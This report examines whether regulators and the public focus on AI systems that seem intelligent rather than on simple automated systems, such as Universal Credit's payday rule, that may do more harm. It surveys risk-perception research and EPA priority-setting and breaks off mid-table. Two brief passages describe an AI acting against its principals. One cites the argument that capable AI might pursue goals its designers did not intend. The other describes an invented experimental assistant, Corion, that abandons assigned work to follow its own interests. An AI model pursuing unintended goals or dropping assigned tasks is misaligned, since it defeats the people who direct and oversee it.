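# Does AI safety oversight follow apparent intelligence or expected harm?

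## The claim and what would make it true

Public bodies and companies use software to decide who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview and who gets bail. Much of this software follows fixed rules or simple statistics, and few people think of it as intelligent. This report calls such software ordinary automated systems. Advanced AI systems are built on large, highly capable models. They include current chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Since at least 2020, critics have argued that the public and regulators watch the advanced systems and neglect the ordinary ones, which may do more harm. Inspectors and legislative time are scarce, so focusing too much on either kind of system could leave harm from the other unchecked.

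Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, runs on an ordinary computer system. Each month the system adds up the wages the claimant received, ignores a set amount (the "work allowance") and deducts a fixed share of the rest (63% in 2018) from the benefit. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, and her employer paid her on the last working day. Her benefit month started on the last day of the calendar month. Whenever that day fell on a weekend, her wages came early, and the system counted two paydays in one benefit month and none in the next. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal put her benefit at about £750 for a month with one payday, about £480 with two and over £900 with none. She lost money overall because she couldn't use the allowance in a month without wages. At the 2018 allowance of £192,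 each lost allowance cost her 63% of that sum, or £121. This happened four times in 2018, so she lost £484 that year. She told the court that £500 was "a huge amount of money" to her.

The court declared the calculation "irrational and unlawful" for claimants in her position, in an order that the Upper Tribunal (2023) later quoted. The judges accepted that the ruling might affect up to 85,000 people, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

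Lawmakers have responded differently to chatbots. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states, plus three federal proposals. About half concerned companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that twelve states had companion chatbot laws by the middle of the year, though it names only eleven. Critics have this sort of contrast in mind, although a British benefit rule and a season of American legislation do not make a controlled comparison.

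Human Rights Watch's *The Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About* (2024) makes the claim most plainly, arguing that some of the least-watched algorithms can inflict the most harm and giving Universal Credit as an example. Other critics make different distinctions. In Princeton Engineering's *'AI Snake Oil'*, an interview from about two years after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish generative AI, which produces text or images, from predictive AI, which scores people on what they will probably do. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on that over the End-of-Humanity Hype* contrasts present harms with imagined extinction. Its present harms include deepfake pornography, which comes from quite advanced software, so the article could be right even if simple systems are not neglected.

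### Seeming clever

Perceived sophistication is how intelligent, complex or autonomous a system seems to people, regardless of how it actually works. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) separates perceived intelligence, the impression that a system is knowledgeable and capable, from anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute a personality or intentions to it. The two often occur together, but a chess program can seem brilliant without seeming to have a personality or intentions.

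Real capability, which is how well a system performs, usually on standard tests, differs from apparent intelligence, and technical complexity differs from both. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, contrasts the language model GPT-3, with its billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with the algorithm that British regulators used to award exam grades in 2020. The grading algorithm used decades-old statistical methods, and the outcry over it led senior officials to resign.

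Autonomy is how far a system's makers let it run without a user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose it separately from capability. A strong agent that must ask before every step has less autonomy than a program that only does sums but runs all day unsupervised. Universal Credit's monthly calculation is close to such a program. Specialists blur the distinction too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most tests of an agent's autonomy rely on capability scores.

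How intelligent a system appears also depends on who is judging it. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) asked 98 AI researchers whether various devices used AI, and 80% agreed at least somewhat that automated licence-plate readers did. Earlier research cited in the paper found that city employees did not class the readers as AI. Presentation can also make a simple system look more intelligent, as when news articles illustrate what Kapoor calls "glorified Excel spreadsheets" with pictures of the Terminator.

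### Four layers of oversight

"Oversight" covers public attention, legal coverage, legal duties and actual checking, and a system can have plenty of one and none of another.

Attention is what the press, the public and legislators talk about. Ninety-eight bills are a sign of attention, but most bills never become law. Legal coverage is whether a law applies to a system. New York City set up a task force in 2017 to examine the city's automated decisions, and O'Shaughnessy recounts that it got stuck on the question of coverage, with one agency objecting that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. After eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight.

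Legal duties are what the law requires of the systems it covers, and when those requirements begin. The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, a class that depends on what a system is used for. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a postponement took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice on the site of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside products. A system can therefore be covered by the Act today without having to meet any of its high-risk duties for another year.

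Oversight in practice depends on whether anyone checks. New York City's law on hiring software covers far more than apparently intelligent systems, since its definition includes "statistical modeling" and "data analytics". Employers must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. For its own software, the city relies on agencies to report what they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), so a tool that an agency leaves out may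 never be inspected.

Older law also counts as oversight. Ms Johnson won without the help of any AI statute, under the general rule that a minister may not act irrationally. CPAG's *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now* records that she brought her claim in April 2018 and that the department devised a remedy in November 2020. That is slow, but anyone who counts only AI laws will overstate how badly simple systems are neglected.

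### Expected harm

Judging whether oversight is misplaced requires a measure of where it should go. The usual measure is expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, summed over all possible harms.

Expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Expected harm is p × h, where p is the probability of a harm in a given year and h is its size. In an invented example, System A makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs somebody $1,000. That is 20,000 errors and $20 million a year. System B does no harm in almost every year, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its expected harm is $10 million a year, half of A's. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, B's expected harm is $100 million a year, five times A's. The two are equal at 1 in 5,000.

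| Invented system | Expected harm per year | Chance of ten years without any harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | practically zero |
| B, at 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 99.9% |
| B, at 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 99.0% |

The last column shows that ten quiet years are almost equally likely under either estimate for B. The record of past harm is therefore little help in choosing between the estimates, even though the ranking depends on which is true. B's harm is tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from very unlikely but very large events. A's harm depends on exposure, meaning the number of people, decisions, miles or conversations in which a system could do harm, so doubling A's decisions doubles its expected harm.

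The opposing argument also rests on this point. An article in Lawfare argues that the more complex and capable an AI system is, the more harm it might do if it pursued goals its designers did not intend. O'Shaughnessy, who wants simple algorithms regulated, grants that complex ones can fail without warning in conditions absent from their training data, and that their reasoning is often impossible to explain. If greater capability raises the risk of extreme harm, and systems that seem clever usually are capable, then a public that worries about clever-seeming machines may be following expected harm fairly well without calculating it.

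Expected harm counts a dollar lost by a bank the same as a dollar lost by Ms Johnson. It also leaves out how much harm oversight could prevent, which a regulator with a fixed budget would most want to know. Suppose an inspection regime would halve A's errors, and the same money would cut B's chance of disaster by a tenth. At B's higher probability, either option would save $10 million a year, although B's expected harm is five times A's.

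### The four premises

The critics' claim is really four claims, and each could fail without the others.

The first premise is that people worry more about systems that seem intelligent. A survey finding that people fear chatbots more than benefit formulas would support this only weakly, because the two differ in many other ways. A better test would describe the same system to two groups, as clever to one and as plain to the other. If both groups worried equally, or if the clever description made people more trusting, the result would count against the premise.

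Next, that worry has to shape official priorities and laws. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 policy documents on AI and found that 57% of the definitions compared machines with human thought or behaviour, whereas about two thirds of the researchers they surveyed preferred definitions based on rational thinking or behaviour. Human-like definitions, they argue, suit hypothetical future machines and may draw effort away from systems already in use. The evidence for this is limited, because many of the documents came from companies and campaign groups, 15 of the 40 did not define AI at all, and a report's definition may not determine what inspectors examine. The premise would be weaker if statutes sorted systems by what they are used for, or if new laws followed lawsuits and lobbying more closely than public mood. A compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations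 used to train a model, would be a mixed case, because it singles out advanced systems but does so by their scale rather than by how intelligent they seem.

The third premise is that ordinary systems account for a larger share of expected harm than of oversight. Critics can easily find examples of harm. Even a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, can discriminate severely in lending or hiring, according to *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts with little more than averaging. Narayanan says that predictive AI has "by far" the most impact on people's lives. But impact includes good decisions as well as bad ones, and a count of injured people has to be divided by exposure to give a rate of harm. Incident databases, which are public collections of reported harms and near-harms,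 also list cases without giving a rate. Low rates of harm from ordinary systems would count against the premise, as would a credible estimate that the tail risk of advanced systems outweighs all of these harms. The premise would also fail if courts, auditors and ombudsmen already gave ordinary systems oversight in proportion to their expected harm.

The last premise is that ordinary systems are less secure against intruders and tampering as a result of the neglect. This does not follow from the examples above, which concern systems working as their owners intended. Evidence that ordinary systems are no easier to break into would refute the premise. Evidence that they are weak because they are old, or because their owners are short of money, would refute only the claim that neglect is the cause.

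### Neglect and its causes

The critics claim that officials and the public overlook benefit software because it seems simple. Proving that the software gets too little oversight would not prove that this is the reason. Some people in the field do treat simplicity as a reason for less oversight. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests that agents which only execute predefined workflows "may require minimal oversight". The New York agency that worried about spreadsheets is better evidence, because its stated objection was simplicity, though agencies also have their own reasons for not wanting to be examined.

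Other cases suggest different explanations. In the Universal Credit litigation, the government conceded that the result was arbitrary for these women but argued that other considerations outweighed a fix. It had deliberately chosen a simple rule that a computer could apply to millions of claims without an official's judgment. Human Rights Watch itself blames austerity as much as software. When Arkansas handed its assessments of disabled people's home care to an algorithm, it also lowered the weekly cap from 56 hours to 46. After legal challenges, the state made officials check the algorithm's results, but arbitrary cuts continued. In New York, a law on automated decisions clearly covered the hiring tools, but the city barely checked them.

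The attention to chatbots also has rival explanations. MultiState says that lawmakers responded as the systems became "more sophisticated", as the critics would predict. The Future of Privacy Forum connects the bills to incidents of self-harm and to 13 lawsuits, most brought by parents. A legislator who reads those complaints could want a law without having any view on how intelligent chatbots are. Many of the bills also restrict features that make a chatbot seem like a person, so lawmakers may be reacting to anthropomorphism more than to apparent intelligence.

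The right remedy depends on why officials overlook a system. If they overlook it because it looks like a spreadsheet, a broader legal definition would help. If they overlook it because the people it harms are poor and seldom sue, legal aid would do more good than even the broadest definition.

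## Do people worry more about systems that seem intelligent?

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used economic data to investigate why people fear some technologies more than others. He assumed that society had found a roughly correct balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so he treated the risks people tolerated as acceptable to them. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues doubted this. In 1978 they asked people to score a list of hazards on numerical scales and looked for patterns in the scores. Hundreds of later studies have drawn on this approach, called the psychometric model of risk perception. The original version has no scale for intelligence, but it identifies traits that could make people fear a machine that seems intelligent.

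### Dread and death counts

The 76 participants in the 1978 study were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some judged how much each of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power, benefited society, and others judged the risk of dying from each. Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. Five of these covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, and whether a careful or skilful person can avoid the harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or feel instinctive dread, and how likely death is when something goes wrong. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber,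 2016) closely follows the wording of these scales.

The answers overlap. For instance, people who call a risk voluntary also tend to call it controllable and well known. Fischhoff's team used factor analysis, a statistical method that condenses overlapping scores into a few underlying dimensions, and found two. "Dread risk" is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, are almost certain to kill when they strike, and frighten people on a gut level. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that are new, involuntary, slow to act and poorly understood.

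Laypeople's judgments of a hazard depend most on how much dread it evokes, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The more dread a hazard evokes, the riskier laypeople rate it and the more strictly they want it regulated. Experts' ratings follow the expected number of deaths per year much more closely. Ignorance does not fully explain the difference, because laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths were fairly close to the technical figures, but their risk ratings did not follow those estimates. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor killed nobody immediately, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later deaths, yet it shook the whole American nuclear industry.

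Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Handguns averaged 77, nuclear power 64, smoking 56, motor vehicles 50, vaccinations 20 and food colouring 17. Car crashes kill and injure many more people every year than nuclear power. The ranking had barely changed since the 1970s, though dread had become more influential. Neither sample was large, and the first was far from typical of Americans, but other researchers have found similar dimensions with other groups and longer lists of hazards.

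So public worry can depart systematically from expected harm, as the critics' argument requires, but it is less clear that it departs in the direction they describe. A machine that seems intelligent might score high on both dimensions, since it is new, hard to understand and perhaps hard to control. Universal Credit's payday rule uses old arithmetic and costs people money one household at a time, so it should score low on newness and catastrophe. But claimants do not choose the rule, and Ms Johnson could not have changed the calendar, however careful she was. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that a risk's voluntariness and controllability both contribute more to dread now than in 1978. The model therefore does not clearly predict how much people would worry about such a system. If they did worry little about it, the reason might be that it is familiar or rarely kills anyone, rather than that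 it is simple.

Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that psychometric studies ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears or overlooks. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk helps policy even if it cannot settle every question. That is fair, but the objection still applies here because surveys give people a list of hazards. People who have never heard of the payday rule can't dread it, however they would rate it in a survey.

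### Changing only the name

If apparent intelligence drives worry, people should feel more uneasy about software when somebody calls it "artificial intelligence" than when somebody calls it "a computer program". An early test of such labels, from before ChatGPT's release, comes from Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In their first study, each of 397 participants, most of them British, saw one of ten terms that researchers use for decision-making software:

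- algorithm
- artificial intelligence
- automated system
- computer
- computer program
- decision support system
- machine learning
- robot
- sophisticated statistical model
- technical system

Participants learned nothing about what the software did. They rated the thing that the term brought to mind on several properties, using five-point scales.

Participants thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more complex than "automated system", "decision support system" or "computer", and less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot". They also gave it more human characteristics, such as intentions, than they gave most of the other terms. But they did not think it more capable than a computer or a computer program, and the label did not reliably change whether they expected the software to beat a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.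 Langer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with a human may have hidden some differences, because it invites people to treat every term as "not a human".

The labels had real but modest effects on people's answers. The label accounted for 44% of the variation in answers about familiarity, 14% each for control and human-likeness, and only 11% for complexity. Most of the disagreement about how complex a system seemed therefore came from something other than its name.

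In the second study, 622 participants read about an employee called Chris. In one version of the story, software assigned him to check a machine part in a factory. In the other, it evaluated his performance at a call centre from the content and tone of his calls. Each participant either saw one of six labels for the software or read that a human manager had made the decision. They then rated the decision's fairness and their trust in it on seven-point scales.

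Participants considered decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer than the same decisions by "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and the "robot", more. These results don't clearly support the critics, because the plainest of the six labels, "computer program" and "automated system", had no reliable advantage over "artificial intelligence" on trust or fairness. "Sophisticated statistical model" did have an advantage, though it doesn't sound simple. Among the software labels, it was also the best regarded for judging Chris's calls and the worst regarded for assigning his maintenance work. Ratings on a third measure, a seven-question scale of whether the procedure was just, did not change with the label.

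The task made a more consistent difference. Participants rated software lower on all three measures when it evaluated an employee than when it assigned maintenance work. For the call centre, they trusted every kind of software, including the computer program, less than a human manager.

Neither study measured perceived risk. A person can distrust a work rota without fearing it, so these results bear on the premise only indirectly. They suggest that people associate the word "AI" with some of the traits that the psychometric model links to fear, especially a lack of control, but not that people worry less whenever software sounds ordinary.

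### A machine with its own goals

People also attribute independence and feelings to clever machines. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested these two impressions in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The researchers changed only how independent Corion was and whether it could feel.

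In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of others. In their example, a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, and Corion switched itself on, gave up its calculations and chose to read about wind and heat. The other half read the opposite. In their example, the same breeze came, but Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on for a new calculation. As intended, the first group rated Corion as more autonomous, with an average of 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 12 in the second group.

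Participants then rated their agreement with statements about harm, such as that robots and AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people", and with proposals to ban certain advanced kinds of AI. The autonomous description raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This is a *d* of 0.28, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

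*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

A randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would rate the harm higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58% of the time (*d* = 0.28), compared with 50% if the description had no effect. Support for bans did not reliably change (*d* = 0.12).

In the second experiment, 256 new participants read about a Corion that either could or could not sense and feel. In the sentient version, the breeze filled it with intense pleasure. Perceived harm rose by a similar amount (*d* = 0.32), and this time support for bans rose too (*d* = 0.30). But readers of the sentient version also rated Corion about 37 points more autonomous, although the researchers meant to change only its capacity to feel. The extra worry may have come from the autonomy that people inferred.

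Pauketat and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 741 people, to separate the effects of autonomy and sentience. Corion was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy again raised perceived harm, but sentience did not. Sentience also slightly lowered support for bans, reversing the earlier result. The researchers suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release may have changed how people react to such stories, or that the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" may have clashed with what people already understood by those words. They dropped the labels for the fourth experiment, with 1,451 people. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, though only just, and neither description affected support for bans.

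The statistics for the third and fourth experiments correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.24 and 0.11 for autonomy's effect on perceived harm. The largest sample gave the smallest effect, and the average of the three results, weighted by sample size, is about 0.17. Pauketat and colleagues also report far higher pooled figures, 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience, but these average over every outcome in the experiments, including whether Corion seemed to have a mind, so they don't measure worry.

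The small effect could be an underestimate, because the harm questions concerned AI in general, and a reader might find Corion alarming without changing their mind about other machines. However, an assistant that abandons its assigned work to follow its own interests gives a sensible reader some grounds for expecting trouble. The experiments therefore show that apparent autonomy raises worry a little, but not that the extra worry is misplaced. They also varied Corion's apparent autonomy rather than its intelligence, since both versions were equally good at maths.

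### What people fear AI doing

Surveys cannot isolate causes as experiments can, but they show how apparent intelligence ranks among people's worries. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, surveyed 891 people in Germany about AI in medicine, hiring and lending. They distinguished between systems that recognise patterns, predict, recommend and decide. In medicine, people saw no great threat in software that recognised an illness, predicted its course or recommended a therapy. They were more apprehensive about software that chose the treatment on its own. Recognising a disease in a scan seems to take at least as much intelligence as choosing the treatment, so worry here followed the power to decide. People also found medical AI less threatening than AI that screens applicants for jobs or loans.

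A broader German survey, reported in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), applied the psychometric approach to AI itself. 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years. They rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which a positive risk score means that people lean towards "high risk". The table gives some of the results.

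| In ten years, AI... | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Benefit: public | Benefit: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | 67.1 | 64.7 | −27.6 | −3.7 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 58.0 | 56.3 | −29.7 | −2.3 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 49.0 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 42.1 | 29.0 | −13.4 | 21.2 |
| flies airplanes autonomously | 37.0 | −13.0 | 14.2 | 49.3 |
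| learns faster than humans | 34.6 | 8.6 | 21.6 | 44.4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 4.9 | 32.3 | 54.3 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 2.3 | −34.5 | 29.4 | 75.9 |
| talks with old people in care | −5.9 | −23.1 | 25.9 | 42.7 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 34.7 | 19.3 | −5.2 | 15.3 |

The public rated superhuman intelligence well above average for risk, sixteenth of the 71 statements, but rated an AI that "learns faster than humans" almost exactly average. AI that hires and fires ranked higher, at seventh. The three highest scores went to misuse by criminals, supervision of private life and control of warfare, which are fears about how people use AI.

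Some everyday uses rank low for risk, including AI that helps with tasks or determines people's leisure activities (18.4). But the public rated sorting applicants for employers and for banks above average for risk, even though both can be done with quite simple statistics. A conversation partner for old people, which is close to what a companion chatbot does, was among the three statements rated safest. The German ratings give no sign of a general fear of machines that talk, although a statement about elderly care would not remind people of the self-harm cases that helped prompt the American chatbot bills.

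The public saw more risk than the experts in most things, whether or not they seemed intelligent. The two groups' risk scores differ by less than 2 points on hiring and by 33 on superhuman intelligence, which could support the critics by suggesting that laypeople overreact to apparent intelligence. But the average gap across all statements was 15 points, and the gap on self-flying airplanes was 50. The experts' scores are also not a reliable standard for judging the public's. Older studies could compare experts' judgments with death counts, but no such count exists for superhuman AI. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so the expert score for a statement rests on about 25 people's answers.

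Perceived benefit may explain more of the pattern than apparent intelligence does. Across the 71 statements, the riskier people found a development, the less useful they tended to find it. The public rated medical diagnosis by AI the most useful development and gave it a below-average risk score, although a wrong diagnosis can kill. It considered AI hiring decisions useless and risky, yet diagnosing illness surely seems to take at least as much intelligence as choosing between job applicants. In overall judgments of AI, benefit counted for about twice as much as risk among the public and about three times as much among the experts.

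In the public half of the survey, 45.3% of respondents said AI governance should concentrate on human control and supervision, while 4.8% chose diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, according to an earlier paper, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). The preference for control fits the experiments on autonomy. The paper also warns that its choice of statements may have biased the results, since many of them, such as the one about criminals, describe something plainly bad.

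The more serious limitation for the premise is that every statement in the survey was about AI. Respondents did not rate automated systems that weren't called AI, such as a payroll formula or a credit score. The results therefore allow comparisons between uses of AI, but not between advanced AI systems and ordinary automated ones.

### The same harm from a cleverer machine

None of these studies varies how intelligent a system seems while holding its expected harm fixed. The call-centre experiment came closest, because the software did the same job under every name. But Langer and colleagues gave no error rate, so participants could have imagined a different one for each name. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment by Stein and colleagues that compared a complex AI with a simple algorithm. People found the complex AI eerie whether or not it had a human-like body, but found the simple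 algorithm eerie only when it had one. This suggests that apparent complexity can unsettle people even without a human-like body, although finding a system eerie is different from expecting it to cause harm.

Experimenters who described one system as clever to some people and as plain to others would therefore also have to tell everyone how many people the system affects, how often it errs, how much harm each error does and whether victims can appeal. Participants would rate their worry about that particular system and say whether they wanted inspectors to check it.

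Even then, the answer would need careful interpretation, because people may not accept the figures they are given. Someone who believes that an intelligent machine can fail in ways its makers never tested will add a tail risk that the experimenters left out. They would worry more because they expect more harm, and they might be right. Others may assume that a more intelligent machine makes fewer mistakes and trust it too much. Researchers could partly address this by asking participants for their own estimates of harm, as the early psychometric work did when it asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths. If apparent intelligence raised worry even among people who gave the same estimate, the critics would have the evidence they need.

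For now, the premise holds only in a weak form. People worry slightly more about AI after reading about a machine that acts on its own, and they think of "AI" as harder to control than a computer program. Intelligence could plausibly add to worry in its own right, but these studies do not establish that, and what a system does seems to matter more. This is a problem for the critics' explanation as well as their premise. Germans rated AI that hires and fires as riskier than AI that outthinks humanity, so a dull job does not reassure people once they know a machine is doing it. If people pay little attention to the simple software that already sorts job applicants, the reason may be that they do not know it is there.

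## Does public worry set official priorities?

Public worry changes oversight only if officials act on it. One of the best-documented tests of whether they do comes from pollution regulation. In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked his staff to compare the risks of all the problems the agency might tackle. *Unfinished Business*, the report they published in February 1987, let readers compare the agency's effort with both expert estimates of risk and public opinion.

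### The EPA ranks its own problems

About 75 career managers and experts spent nine months on the project. They divided environmental problems into 31 areas, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. Four groups then ranked the areas, each for a different type of harm: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. They had no agreed way to weigh fish deaths against cancer cases, for example, and they did not combine the four rankings.

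Morgenstern, the director of the office that published the report, described its results in a 1987 conference paper, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*. The table compares his account with polls from 1984 to 1986, which a member of the project team summarised in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987).

| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | EPA's effort | Public concern |
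|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | medium to low | high | high |
| Indoor air pollution | high for health | low | low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | high for health | low | low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | high for health | low | medium |
| Pesticide residues on food | high to medium | low | medium |
| Global warming | high for ecosystems, low for health | low | low |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | mixed | low | high |

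Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks. In 1990 the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reached much the same conclusion, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Chemical plant accidents, in the last row of the table, are an exception. The public ranked them third among fifteen environmental risks, but the agency put little effort into them.

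Worry about hazardous waste extended far beyond the people at risk. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought that toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. The EPA's experts agreed that some sites were very dangerous, but ranked the problem lower because few people lived near one.

The experts' ranking was partly guesswork. They had good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, for example, but little or none on the hundreds or thousands of other chemicals that might belong in that category. They also ranked only the risk that remained under existing controls. A problem could therefore rank low because the EPA was already controlling it, and cutting the budget could bring the harm back. Morgenstern thought this was true of industrial water pollution but not of hazardous waste, where the risk looked low even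 without much past effort. Likewise, a closely watched AI system may have a good safety record only because people watch it.

The project also did not examine how much it would cost the agency to reduce each risk. Morgenstern suspected that extra money would do more good on the neglected problems, but he acknowledged that nobody had done the analysis.

A match between public opinion and official effort does not prove that opinion caused the effort. Congress gave the EPA much of its agenda through nine major laws, many with detailed goals and deadlines. GAO's auditors thought public perceptions often reached the agency through these laws. Morgenstern described another cause, which has little to do with the public. An established programme can defend its budget with staff, outside supporters and years of data, whereas a new one struggles to make its case. An agency can neglect a problem because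 it has no data on it, even if nobody considers it dull.

### How publicity and worry feed each other

People tend to think an event is likely if they can easily recall an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how it can spread through a society. People who know little about a danger take their neighbours' worry as evidence, while some who have doubts keep quiet because doubters look callous. Public conversation then contains more alarm and less doubt. Examples become easier to recall, so the danger seems even more likely and more people join in. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Activists, companies and politicians can start one deliberately, for selfish or unselfish reasons.

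Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built on or near the site. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. The EPA said in early 1978 that the contamination was not threatening, but a resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door organising protests and eventually appeared on national television.

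Officials then added to the alarm. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and a month later he published a report that called the site a "time bomb". The governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families at the state's expense. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

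Kuran and Sunstein consider this a costly mistake. They cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among residents, and they wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved a significant risk to anyone. Still, a school on top of a chemical dump would have worried parents even without a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing a society to face long-ignored problems.

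The case shows that publicity can help to pass a law, but the EPA had begun drafting one before the scare. Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases to illustrate costly errors, so we can't use them to estimate how often public alarm misleads officials. The commissioner and the governor both responded to the public's fear and added to it, so public opinion and official priorities may have come to match because each shaped the other.

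This account offers a different explanation for the neglect of ordinary automated systems. A cascade needs a story that people can picture and repeat. The parents who sued chatbot companies after their children harmed themselves have such a story, but a wage payment that falls in the wrong benefit month is hard to explain. If that is why lawmakers overlook Universal Credit's payday rule, they are not overlooking it because the software seems simple. The outcry over the British exam-grading algorithm showed that simple software can set off a cascade.

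### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics believe that dramatic warnings about AI also draw attention away from the harm it already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

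In each study, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely that was within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

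The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The number in brackets is a P-value adjusted for the many comparisons in the studies. A small value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
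| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

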